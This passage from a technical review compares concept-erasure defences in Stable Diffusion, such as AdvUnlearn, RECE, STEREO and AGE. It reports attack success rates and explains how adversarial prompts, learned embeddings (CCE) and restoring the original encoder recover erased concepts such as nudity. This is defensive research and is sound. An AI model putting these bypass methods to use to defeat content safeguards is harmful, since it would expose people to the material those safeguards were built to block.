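| ImageNet | 51.41% | 45.07% | 19.10 |
| COCO | 38.03% | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The filter's benefit makes sense, because a retention prompt that tends to produce nudity trains the model to preserve what the other loss is erasing. The gap between ImageNet and COCO is harder to explain. FID barely changed, but the CLIP score fell from 0.301 with unfiltered ImageNet objects to 0.290 with filtered COCO objects. Raising the weight on the retention loss from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300 but also increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%. The final method uses a weight of 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects.

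These scores may overstate AdvUnlearn's retention, since the test captions and the retention prompts both come from COCO and describe the same sort of everyday scene. Farashah and colleagues tested retention of concepts closer to the erased ones. They erased one, five or ten celebrities and checked whether the model could still generate 100 others. In all three tests, AdvUnlearn preserved fewer of them than TEA did.

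### Why the text encoder may suit this training

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 123 million weights, roughly a seventh as many as the U-Net. Training the encoder can change the meaning of a prompt once, while training the U-Net has to change the responses of many cross-attention layers. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found visual attributes concentrated in a few parts of the text encoder but spread widely across the U-Net.

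The number of encoder layers that need training depends on the concept. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory results. For nudity it did not, and training more layers kept improving robustness. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) also places visual attributes mainly in the early layers, and reports that updating only those layers saves time and memory. The nudity result suggests that these savings may not extend to broad concepts under attack, because many different phrases can lead to nudity and the first layer does little to combine the words of a phrase.

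AdvUnlearn trains only the text encoder, but this doesn't save as much computation as it could. The loss compares noise predictions, so every gradient still has to pass back through the frozen U-Net. S-GRACE, the method in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), avoids this in its erasure step by comparing the encoder's outputs directly.

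A trained encoder can also work in other models. Zhang and colleagues took the encoder from their nudity experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into three other models without further training:

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
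| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The transfer to version 1.5 worked at least as well as the original erasure, as expected for such a similar model. Protogen and DreamShaper are community models that differ more from version 1.4, and their U-Nets may draw nudity from embeddings that produce harmless images with the 1.4 U-Net. The attacker in the training loop tested prompts only on the 1.4 U-Net. A result of 16.20% in one model is weak evidence about another, so a developer who reuses the encoder would need to run the attacks again on the new model.

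Training only the text encoder also leaves the U-Net unchanged, so it retains everything it learned about the erased concept. AdvUnlearn therefore extends erasure to unprotected prompt wordings but is not designed to remove visual knowledge.

### Thirty attack steps or one

The inner search accounts for most of the training time. With 30 attack steps, an iteration took 78.57 seconds on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card, which comes to about 22 hours for the full 1,000 iterations. Zhang and colleagues also tried a single step, using a shortcut from image classification called the fast gradient sign method:

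$$\delta = \delta_0 - \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c_e + \delta_0)\big)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the random starting prefix, and the plus sign means attaching it to the prompt. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each number in the prefix would help the attacker. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number moves by the same amount $\alpha$.

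| Attack steps | ASR | FID | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 78.57 |
| 1 | 28.87% | 19.92 | 12.13 |

The one-step version finishes in about three and a half hours. Using one attack step instead of 30 makes training only six or seven times faster because the weight update also takes time. If every attack step takes equally long, these figures imply about 2.3 seconds per attack step and 10 seconds for everything else in each training iteration.

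On 142 prompts, the two attack success rates correspond to 30 and 41 successes. The better search made the model more robust, which is the clearest evidence that adversarial prompts help when training the text encoder. The effect is modest, though. Using 30 steps instead of one lowered the attack success rate by eight points, while switching from unfiltered ImageNet prompts to filtered COCO prompts lowered it by 30.

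Short searches are weak partly because of randomness. According to Yin and colleagues, AdvUnlearn draws one random noise level and one noise sample at each attack step, so a one-step attack depends on a single draw. They argue that searches with so few samples produce embeddings that represent the concept poorly.

RACE reduces computation in a different way, by taking several gradient steps at one noise level. To check that such an attack could work, Kim and colleagues first attacked an ESD model at a single noise level, repeating the test at intervals of 100 from 1 to 1,000. The attack could restore nudity, and it succeeded more often at noise levels above 500, where the broad layout of an image is still undecided. In AEGIS, Li and colleagues return to single gradient steps, using one to update the adversarial prompt and one to update the erasure target.

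### Testing the defence with learned embeddings

Zhang and colleagues used UnlearnDiffAtk as their main test because its loss differs from the one used in training. P4D, which shares the training loss, did slightly worse than UnlearnDiffAtk against the finished model, succeeding on 19.72% of nudity prompts. Two other text attacks, PEZ and PH2P, did not exceed a 6% success rate on any concept tested.

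The results changed with CCE, the attack that learns a new embedding from example images. Two later papers, *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) and *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025), also ran CCE against AdvUnlearn.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, Zhang and colleagues | CCE, Zhang and colleagues | CCE, Srivatsan and colleagues | CCE, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
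| Nudity | 21.13% | 39.44% | 66.31% | not tested |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 28% | 51.80% | 83% |
| Church | 6% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% | 91.00% | not tested |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% | not tested | 76% (average with two other classes) |

The rates were much higher in the outside tests than in the original paper. Differences in procedure could explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues inserted the learned embedding into their existing test prompts, which describe whole scenes. For styles and objects, the other two groups used short templates, such as "a photo of a" followed by the embedding, which give the model fewer other things to draw.

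A comparison with the unedited model shows how little protection remained in some cases. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, CCE produced Van Gogh's style 86% of the time in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 83% of the time after AdvUnlearn. For Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and the robot R2D2, the average fell only from 97% to 95%, although UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded just 3% of the time on the same erased models. Srivatsan and colleagues found more benefit for nudity, where CCE succeeded on 86.31% of prompts against ESD and 66.31% against AdvUnlearn. (Text attacks aren't always harmless either. For three celebrities, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 52% with UnlearnDiffAtk.)

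Continuous embeddings give an attacker more options because a text prompt can only use the embeddings of existing tokens, the words and word fragments in the encoder's vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 49,408 of them. UnlearnDiffAtk adds five tokens to a nudity prompt, which allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, but these are still isolated points. CCE can use any point in a 768-dimensional space, including points far from every token. It can also follow the gradient in small steps, whereas a text attack has to end on a real token and may lose some of its progress when it moves to one.

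Nguyen and colleagues found working attacks in the extra room. They learned several embeddings for the same concept from the original model, then used Concept Ablation to erase one of them. The others stopped working too. Their cosine similarity to the erased one, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, ranged from 0.6 to 1. The researchers then used textual inversion on the erased model to find a new embedding that recovered the concept, and its similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4. Erasing one embedding had disabled nearby embeddings but not more distant ones, and they concluded that a concept occupies a subspace of embeddings.

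The vocabulary can't fully explain AdvUnlearn's failures, because its inner search also uses a continuous embedding. That search takes 30 steps from a random starting point with a step size of 0.001, whereas Srivatsan and colleagues run textual inversion for 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005. AdvUnlearn's short search probably stays close to its starting point, and it always keeps the concept's name in the prompt. Srivatsan and colleagues attribute CCE's success to "blind spots", regions of the embedding space that adversarial training never reaches. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE is also vulnerable to CCE.

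The objection that textual inversion might teach the model the concept again is weaker for AdvUnlearn than for ESD. AdvUnlearn never changes the U-Net, which can still generate a tench, so the embedding only has to get a usable signal through the edited encoder.

How much the CCE results matter depends on what the attacker can do. Pham and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights but cannot modify them. A real attacker with the weights could restore the publicly available original text encoder and would not need CCE. AdvUnlearn offers almost no protection against such an attacker, even if its attack success rate is low.

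AdvUnlearn is much better suited to a hosted service that accepts only text, because the attacker there has to rely on prompts prepared with other models. Farashah and colleagues' average of 1.38% is a better guide here than 21.13%, though it also depends on the set-up. For Ring-A-Bell prompts alone, they measured 0.93% and Srivatsan and colleagues measured 0%, while Yin and colleagues measured 16.90% with a different set of prompts and a nudity detector that counted any exposed body part at a lower confidence threshold.

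## STEREO and RECE: searching for what survives, then erasing it

AdvUnlearn's short searches miss many of the embeddings that can bring a concept back. Two other methods from mid-2024, RECE and STEREO, erase the concept, look for an embedding that still recovers it, and then erase that embedding too. RECE calculates the embedding with a formula, so the whole process takes seconds. STEREO learns it by textual inversion, the technique behind the CCE attack, and resists CCE much better.

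### RECE: a formula for the surviving embedding

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built RECE on an earlier method called Unified Concept Editing (UCE). Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding by two matrices, one that helps match the word to regions of the image and one that determines what information the word contributes. UCE changes only these matrices. It looks for a new matrix $W$ that gives the erased concept's embedding $c$ the output that the old matrix gave a replacement $c^*$, such as an empty prompt:

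$$\min_W \; \|Wc - W^{\text{old}}c^*\|^2 + \lambda_2\,\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The full version adds a term for concepts to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, so linear algebra gives the best $W$ without training.

A small example shows how the concept survives. Suppose UCE edits a single matrix that originally leaves embeddings unchanged, and the embeddings of the concept's name and the empty prompt are $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the edited matrix divides the first number of every embedding by 11 and leaves the second alone. The concept's name now gives about $(0.09, 0)$, but the embedding $(11, 0)$ gives $(1,0)$, which is what the name gave before the edit.

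RECE finds such an embedding, $v$, by solving a second least-squares problem over all the edited matrices. With $A_i$ for each original matrix and $B_i$ for its edited version, the problem and its solution are:

$$\min_{v} \; \lambda\|v\|^2 + \sum_i \|A_i c - B_i v\|^2$$

$$v = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i B_i^T B_i\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i B_i^T A_i\Big)\,c$$

In the example, setting $\lambda = 0$ gives $(11,0)$. RECE then applies UCE's edit to $v$, calculates a new embedding from the edited matrices, and repeats. Gong and colleagues used three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles.

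The $\lambda$ term keeps $v$ short, because longer embeddings lead to stronger edits. In the example, erasing an embedding of length $\ell$ multiplies the matrix's response in that direction by $0.1/(\ell^2 + 0.1)$. This factor falls from 1 at $\ell = 0$ toward 0 as $\ell$ grows, so erasing a long embedding almost eliminates the response, along with any other concepts that depend on it. Without the $\lambda$ term, the edited model generated unrelated concepts poorly.

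RECE is fast because neither the search nor the edit needs an image, a noise prediction or a gradient step. It took 3.4 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3,720 seconds for ESD. It changed 2.23% of the U-Net's weights.

But RECE's search is too narrow, because it looks for one embedding that reproduces the old output of every edited matrix, whereas an attacker only needs the picture and may get it from different outputs. After three rounds, the formula's embeddings no longer generated nudity, so Gong and colleagues stopped to avoid damaging the model without any benefit. Yet UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against RECE on 65.49% of their nudity prompts, barely less than the 66.20% for ESD. Ring-A-Bell's success rate was lower against RECE, at 13.38%, compared with 33.10% for UCE and 69.72% for ESD.

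RECE also inherits the biases of the concept's name. A detector found 89 female body parts and one male body part in 60 images that Stable Diffusion generated for "nudity". On a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, RECE reduced the number of female body parts from 204 to 8, but the number of male body parts only from 56 to 10.

### STEREO: search first, then erase once

STEREO's first stage alternates between erasing and attacking. It fine-tunes the U-Net for 200 updates with ESD's negated target. Then it holds the weights fixed and uses textual inversion to learn an embedding that makes the edited model reproduce images of the concept that the original model generated beforehand. The next round of erasure also targets this embedding, so the next inversion has to find a different one. Srivatsan and colleagues first tried using synonyms of the concept's name instead, but CCE could still recover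 a church from the resulting model.

At the end of this stage, STEREO keeps the embeddings and discards the edited weights. The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the whole collection in a single run. Write $d(p)$ for the direction of a prompt $p$ in the original model, meaning its noise prediction minus the unconditional one. Leaving aside a rescaling of part of each direction, the target is

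$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) + (\eta - 1)\Big(d(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d(p_i)\Big)$$

The $p_i$ are the prompts to erase, and $\eta = 2$, so the factor in front is 1. The anchor prompt $a$ describes the concept in some setting. Srivatsan and colleagues give the example "parachute in the sky". Subtracting the parachute direction from this anchor should leave the sky. At each update, STEREO draws an anchor from 200 sentences written by GPT-4.

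In the springer example, the unconditional prediction is $(2,1)$ and the springer direction is $(1,2)$. Suppose the original model predicts $(4, 2.5)$ for "an English springer on a beach", which gives a direction of $(2, 1.5)$. If the name is the only prompt to erase, STEREO's target is $(2,1) + (2,1.5) - (1,2) = (3, 0.5)$. ESD's target was $(1,-1)$, on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction from the springer. STEREO subtracts the springer from an anchor that already contains one, so its target is close to a replacement target, here an empty beach. Real noise predictions may not combine this exactly.

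The original model supplies all these directions, including those for embeddings learned on edited models. The second stage therefore depends on those embeddings still representing the concept in the original model. An experiment suggests that they usually do. Nguyen and colleagues collected embeddings over repeated rounds of erasure, using Concept Ablation instead of ESD, and gave them to the original model. Embeddings from the first four rounds still produced clear traces of every concept tested, but those from the fifth probably no longer produced the celebrities.

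### Why start again from the original

Each round of the first stage computes its target from a copy of the current model, which earlier rounds have already distorted. No term in the loss keeps the weights close to the original, so the damage can accumulate. Many of the weight changes are also useless in the finished model because they only helped to expose the next embedding. Starting again from the original weights avoids both problems.

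Srivatsan and colleagues compared several versions for nudity:

| Version | Starting model for the final erasure | CCE success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, after one erasure | original | 89.47% | 13.37 |
| First stage, after the last erasure | already edited | 54.73% | 50.32 |
| All prompts at once, ESD's target | original | 35.78% | 38.06 |
| All prompts at once, Concept Ablation's target | original | 86.31% | 19.85 |
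| STEREO | original | 4.21% | 15.07 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the FID for STEREO is 15.70.)

The long chain of edits ruined the model and still left it vulnerable to CCE. Starting again with ESD's target improved the FID by about 12 points, and STEREO's target improved it by another 23, so the anchors probably helped more than starting again did. The last three rows start from the same model and use the same search results, but CCE's success rate ranges from 4.21% to 86.31%. The choice of target therefore greatly affected robustness, at least for this one concept.

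Anchors improved robustness as well as retention. With one anchor sentence instead of 200, CCE succeeded on 41.05% of prompts and the FID was 17.28. This may be because a single sentence teaches the model one substitute scene, which may not carry over to other prompts.

The search also made the erasure more robust. When STEREO used the 200 anchors but erased only the prompt "nudity", CCE succeeded on 46.31% of prompts. Adding one learned embedding cut this to 8.42%, and a second cut it to 4.21%. Nguyen and colleagues found that narrower concepts, such as particular characters and celebrities, needed more embeddings. When they ran STEREO's second stage on two learned embeddings, CCE still succeeded 85.32% of the time on average, but with three it succeeded only 3.21% of the time. Their search used a different erasure method, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that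 a developer can't fix the number of rounds in advance and should attack the finished model to check.

### The comparison under attack

In *BARRIER*, Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues (2026) compared methods for erasing nudity. The test uses 95 prompts, so each prompt accounts for about one percentage point.

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
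| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 74.73% | 90.27% | 90.52% | 94.73% | 14.13 |
| ESD | 3.15% | 43.15% | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 |
| UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% | 35.78% | 70.52% | 14.49 |
| RECE | 4.21% | 53.08% | 9.47% | 46.31% | 14.90 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05% | 3.40% | 0.00% | 66.31% | 15.84 |
| STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 |
| BARRIER | 3.15% | 37.89% | 16.84% | 13.68% | 16.61 |

Only the last row is new. The others match Srivatsan and colleagues' published figures exactly, so the table doesn't independently confirm STEREO's results.

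AdvUnlearn and STEREO do about equally well against UnlearnDiffAtk. (AdvUnlearn's own paper reported 21.13%, on a different set of 142 prompts.) Under CCE, they differ by 59 prompts out of 95. CCE gives STEREO an advantage, because STEREO's first stage trains against textual inversion and CCE is textual inversion with a different set of images. The text attacks are a fairer test of how well the defence generalises, since STEREO didn't train on either of them.

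STEREO's advantage also varies by concept. After erasure of the tench, CCE succeeded 9.78% of the time against STEREO and more than 90% of the time against every other method tested. For Van Gogh's style, CCE's success rate was 17.0% against STEREO, 51.8% against AdvUnlearn and 28.0% against plain ESD, so two years of more elaborate defences had improved protection of this concept less than the nudity results suggest. These attacks all work through the text input. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits that bypass the text input still recover concepts from robustly erased models.

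BARRIER trains the model to treat "a photo of a nude person" like "a photo of a person wearing clothes", a fixed replacement target, and doesn't search for attacks. A penalty limits how much the edited layers' outputs can change for internal values just outside the range typical of nude images, but the training can make large changes inside that range.

Miksa and colleagues write that BARRIER's rates under UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE are the lowest of any method without adversarial training. That is true within their table, but the table omits Concept Ablation, which Srivatsan and colleagues had measured at 25.80% under UnlearnDiffAtk. BARRIER's 13.68% under CCE is more impressive, at less than a third of RECE's rate, but it may overstate the protection because CCE learns one embedding and adds it to all 95 prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk optimises five tokens separately for each prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk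 succeeded on 36 prompts, so the model can still generate nudity.

### How much image quality STEREO costs

In the table, STEREO's FID is only 1.57 points worse than the unedited model's. Nguyen and colleagues, at ICCV 2025, described its FID as "nearly double" that of ordinary erasure methods, but their own results show a smaller gap. Across four kinds of concept, STEREO's FID was 26.33 to 28.04, compared with 18.02 to 19.28 for Concept Ablation and 17.04 for the unedited model. That is about 1.4 to 1.6 times Concept Ablation's FID, which is still a far larger loss of image quality than Srivatsan and colleagues reported.

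The two papers mostly erased different concepts, but both included Van Gogh's style:

| Model | FID, Srivatsan and colleagues | FID, Nguyen and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 14.13 | 17.04 | 2.91 |
| Concept Ablation | 14.40 | 18.02 | 3.62 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.45 | 17.73 | 3.28 |
| RACE | 15.94 | 21.32 | 5.38 |
| STEREO | 16.19 | 28.04 | 11.85 |

The choice of concept therefore can't explain the disagreement, and the test images can't fully explain it either. Nguyen and colleagues used 5,000 COCO captions, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. Srivatsan and colleagues don't specify their captions. But a difference in test images should affect every row, and the unedited model's score differs by only about three points.

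The most likely cause is the implementation. Nguyen and colleagues ran the public code for the other three erasure methods but wrote their own version of STEREO. They say they checked it against the published results, and its CLIP score for Van Gogh is 0.30, close to the original 0.308. But they describe STEREO's second stage as pushing the concept away and don't mention the anchors. If their version gave the anchors less influence, that would raise FID, though the similar CLIP scores suggest the anchors weren't missing entirely. Until somebody runs the released code on the same captions, we can only say that erasing Van Gogh with STEREO raises FID by somewhere between 2 and 11 points.

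The papers also disagree about training time. Srivatsan and colleagues measured 42 minutes for STEREO and 147 for the one-step version of AdvUnlearn, while Nguyen and colleagues measured 23 and 15 minutes, respectively.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, SuMa, keeps the repeated search but maps the surviving embeddings onto a close replacement. It takes the replacement from an early stage of the same textual inversion, when an embedding being optimized to produce Grumpy Cat still produces an ordinary cat. When SuMa erased Van Gogh, CCE succeeded 5% of the time and the FID was 17.18. A variant that pushed the embeddings away from the concept, without a replacement, lowered CCE's success rate to 3% but raised the FID to 20.27. The replacement approach failed for nudity because the inversion produced nudity almost immediately, so there was no harmless early embedding to use as a replacement.

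## Adaptive Guided Erasure: choosing the target that spares other concepts

Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which Bui and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, searches for a replacement target that damages other concepts as little as possible. AdvUnlearn, RECE and STEREO instead search for inputs that bring the erased concept back. AGE preserves other concepts unusually well, but in a later test attackers recovered nudity from it more often than from ESD.

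### Damage stays close to the erased concept

Bui and colleagues began by measuring which concepts degrade when a developer erases another. Their test set, NetFive, has 25 ImageNet classes in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one main concept, such as the English springer, and four related ones. To find concepts related to the springer, they generated 500 springer images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran an image classifier on them. "Clumber spaniel" was among the classifier's top ten predictions for 315 of the images, and "Border collie" for 39. Related concepts are therefore those the classifier tends to confuse, which depends more on appearance than on meaning.

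They then erased one concept at a time, using an empty prompt as the replacement. After each erasure, they generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts and measured the percentage for which the classifier's top five guesses included the right class. The damage to a concept is the drop in this percentage compared with the original model.

Erasing the springer badly affected the other four dog breeds and left most other concepts almost unchanged. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which got worse whatever was erased, even Taylor Swift or nudity. The original model already produced a recognisable oboe or bell cote only about 60–80% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were bell cotes and projectors. Erasing one concept could also damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first.

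Counting a label anywhere in the classifier's top five guesses is a lenient test. When Bui and colleagues counted only the first guess, the pattern was less clear, and every erasure lowered the oboe's score by more than 30 percentage points. Erasure does the most damage to concepts near the erased one, but it also has weaker effects on more distant concepts.

### Which replacement does the least damage

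The next experiment kept the erased concept fixed and tested seven replacements for it: a synonym, two related concepts, a general term, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt.

Using a synonym as the target did the least damage to other concepts but also erased the least, because a model that treats "garbage truck" as "waste collection vehicle" still generates garbage trucks. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. In all five groups, the target that erased effectively with the least damage was a closely related concept that wasn't a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for the springer or a moving van for the garbage truck.

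General terms did worse than expected. Bui and colleagues had cited "dog" as a sensible replacement for the springer, but in the experiment it still damaged the other breeds. General terms also erased slightly less completely than the other non-synonyms. Perhaps the picture the model associates with "dog" is further from a springer than a Clumber spaniel is.

### How AGE searches for a target

A developer could pick a close relative by hand, but this becomes tedious with many concepts to erase. AGE automates the choice with a minimax objective, in which the search and the weight updates pull in opposite directions:

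$$\min_\theta \max_{c_t}\; \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_t)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_t)\big\|^2$$

Here $c_e$ is the erased concept and $c_t$ is its replacement. The weight update reduces both terms, which moves the model's prediction for $c_e$ towards the original prediction for $c_t$ and keeps its prediction for $c_t$ unchanged.

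The search looks for the replacement that makes both terms larger. Maximising the first term is meant to rule out synonyms, whose predictions are close to the erased concept's. Maximising the second term finds the concept whose prediction has changed most, which the NetFive results suggest will be closely related to the erased concept. The second term comes from Adversarial Preservation, where Bui and colleagues found that protecting "person" while erasing nudity preserved other concepts much better than protecting a neutral prompt did.

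Some invented numbers, with $\lambda = 1$, show how the terms are supposed to work together:

| Candidate replacement for "English springer" | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer spaniel (synonym) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Clumber spaniel | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Garbage truck | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The first term alone would choose the truck, and the second alone would choose the synonym. Together they choose the Clumber spaniel.

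Nothing guarantees this balance. Before the first weight update the two models are identical, so the second term is zero for every candidate and the search favours whichever is furthest from "English springer". Later, the search could make the opposite mistake and choose a synonym. The first term measures distance from the edited model's current prediction for "English springer". Once that prediction matches a Clumber spaniel, a synonym is far enough from it that it no longer scores badly. The synonym may also have shifted more than any other candidate, so it could score highly on both terms.

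The search also has to choose among words, and gradients can't move from one word to another. AGE handles this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. Each word $i$ on a list has a learnable weight $\pi_i$, and the replacement's embedding is a mixture of the word embeddings in proportions

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\gamma\big)}$$

where the $g_i$ are random numbers that make the search try different words, and $\gamma$ is the temperature. The proportions change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary gradient steps can adjust them. A low temperature makes one word dominate. Without the random numbers, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would mix in those proportions at $\gamma = 1$, but at AGE's setting of $\gamma = 0.1$ the first would make up 98% of the mixture.

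AGE takes one search step before each weight update and saves the weights, so the next search continues from there. To limit computation, it considers only the 100 words on the list whose embeddings are closest to the erased concept's. However, mixing embeddings doesn't always mix the images. When Bui and colleagues blended "English springer" into "church", the images changed gradually, but when they blended it into "Border collie", the images switched suddenly just before the halfway point.

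### Objects: better preservation, with some leakage

The main object test used ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. Bui and colleagues erased five at a time and repeated this for four different sets.

| Method | Images of erased classes not recognised | Images of retained classes recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 16.1 |
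| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% | 19.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% | 16.6 |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% | 16.3 |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% | 16.1 |

A class counted as recognized if it was among the classifier's top five guesses. AGE's erasure was 0.4 points weaker than Adversarial Preservation's, a difference much smaller than the variation between the four sets. Its lead in retention, nearly 16 points, is far too large for that variation to explain. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE preserved 83.4% of retained classes and ESD preserved 75.5%, a much smaller gap than on version 1.4.

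These results depend heavily on the word list. In one of the four sets, Bui and colleagues compared several:

| Word list | Images of erased classes not recognised | Images of retained classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Text encoder's tokens | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Lookalikes suggested by ChatGPT | 41.8% | 96.5% |

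The main test used the ImageNet list, which gives AGE an advantage because the test classes also come from ImageNet. With common English words instead, AGE still preserved far more than ESD, which preserved 56.1% on the same set.

For the last list, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 100 objects that resemble the erased one but are distinct from it. The search then replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the classifier still recognised the erased classes in most images. This shows that the first term can't be relied on to make up for a bad list. It doesn't prove that the term fails to exclude synonyms, because a list of lookalikes leaves the search few good options.

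A harder test erased all 25 NetFive concepts at once and measured 75 others, including 25 similar to the erased ones:

| Method | Images of erased concepts still recognised | Images of the 75 other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 21.7% | 72.1% |
| AGE, common English words | 19.8% | 73.9% |
| AGE, handmade list | 31.4% | 91.8% |
| AGE, ImageNet classes | 34.4% | 91.8% |

When AGE erased about as thoroughly as ESD, it preserved other concepts only slightly better. Its large gains in retention came with weaker erasure. Using the handmade list preserved the 25 similar concepts at 91% on average, compared with 61% for ESD, but the model still produced recognisable buildings of the erased kinds 74.8% of the time.

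AGE was also more vulnerable than ESD to synonyms. Bui and colleagues prompted the models from the main test with terms such as "trash truck" and "chapel". The classifier recognised the erased class in 37.7% of AGE's images and 18.4% of ESD's. No attacker had optimised these prompts, and an ordinary user could easily type them.

### Nudity, without and with an attack

AGE looked stronger on nudity. On the 4,703 prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used for ESD, a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 found exposed body parts in 1.53% of AGE's images, compared with 2.36% for ESD and 1.70% for Adversarial Preservation. At a threshold of 0.3, however, AGE's rate was 5.06%, higher than Adversarial Preservation's 3.64%. AGE had the best FID of the erasure methods tested, at 14.20.

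During training, the search found replacements such as "model", "drawing" and "toy". In the model's embeddings, these words are related to nudity, but less so to the most sensitive body parts. The edited model still showed bare feet but removed most other exposed parts, which is the kind of selective change AGE aims for.

Bui and colleagues didn't test AGE against optimised prompts. Li and colleagues did so when comparing it with AEGIS, on two versions of Stable Diffusion. Each cell gives the attack success rate for AGE first and ESD second:

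| Erased concept | Version | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.4 | 89.45% / 87.94% | 90.14% / 73.24% | 80.28% / 69.72% |
| Nudity | 2.1 | 80.99% / 82.39% | 85.92% / 73.94% | 70.42% / 40.85% |
| Van Gogh | 1.4 | 90% / 62% | 72% / 36% | 76% / 42% |
| Van Gogh | 2.1 | 94% / 70% | 84% / 52% | 84% / 58% |
| Church | 1.4 | 66% / 70% | 62% / 60% | 38% / 58% |
| Church | 2.1 | 82% / 84% | 70% / 76% | 50% / 70% |

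After AGE erased nudity from version 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 128 of 142 prompts, compared with 104 after ESD. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 114 prompts with AGE and 118 on the original model, so the erasure stopped almost none of these attacks. AGE's FID was 16.79, close to the original model's 16.70 and better than ESD's 18.18.

The Van Gogh results for version 1.4 may contain a copying error. AGE's rates under P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are identical to Concept Ablation's, and the rates for the next two methods in the table match those of two others in the same way. Six matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. The results for version 2.1 don't have this problem and show the same weakness.

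AGE did about as well as ESD on churches, and better under Ring-A-Bell. This may be partly because ESD is unusually bad at erasing churches.

### Why a target that spares neighbours can be easy to attack

AGE's minimax objective resembles adversarial training, but its search varies only the replacement. The prompt being erased is always the concept's plain name, so AGE, like ESD, has no defence against wordings that its training never covered. Other methods without adversarial training have the same problem. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), for example, adversarial prompts raised the share of UCE's images that still showed the erased concept from 18.5% to 36.9%.

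This doesn't explain why AGE did worse than ESD on nudity and Van Gogh, but the distance to the target may. Li and colleagues prove that when training comes close enough to its target, the prediction for the erased concept must move by at least roughly the distance between the original prediction and the target. Reaching a distant target therefore requires a large change, but a small change can be enough to reach a close one. In the springer example, the original prediction is $(3,3)$ and ESD's target is $(1,-1)$, a squared distance of 20. If AGE's target is the original prediction for a Clumber spaniel, say $(2.6, 2.4)$, the squared distance is only 0.52, so an adversarial prompt has a much smaller change to undo.

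AGE's retention term probably makes the erased concept easier to recover. It trains the model to keep its original response to a closely related concept, and a synonym or adversarial prompt for the erased concept may depend on many of the same weights. The leakage through "trash truck" and "chapel" fits this explanation, though nobody has isolated the retention term's effect on attacks.

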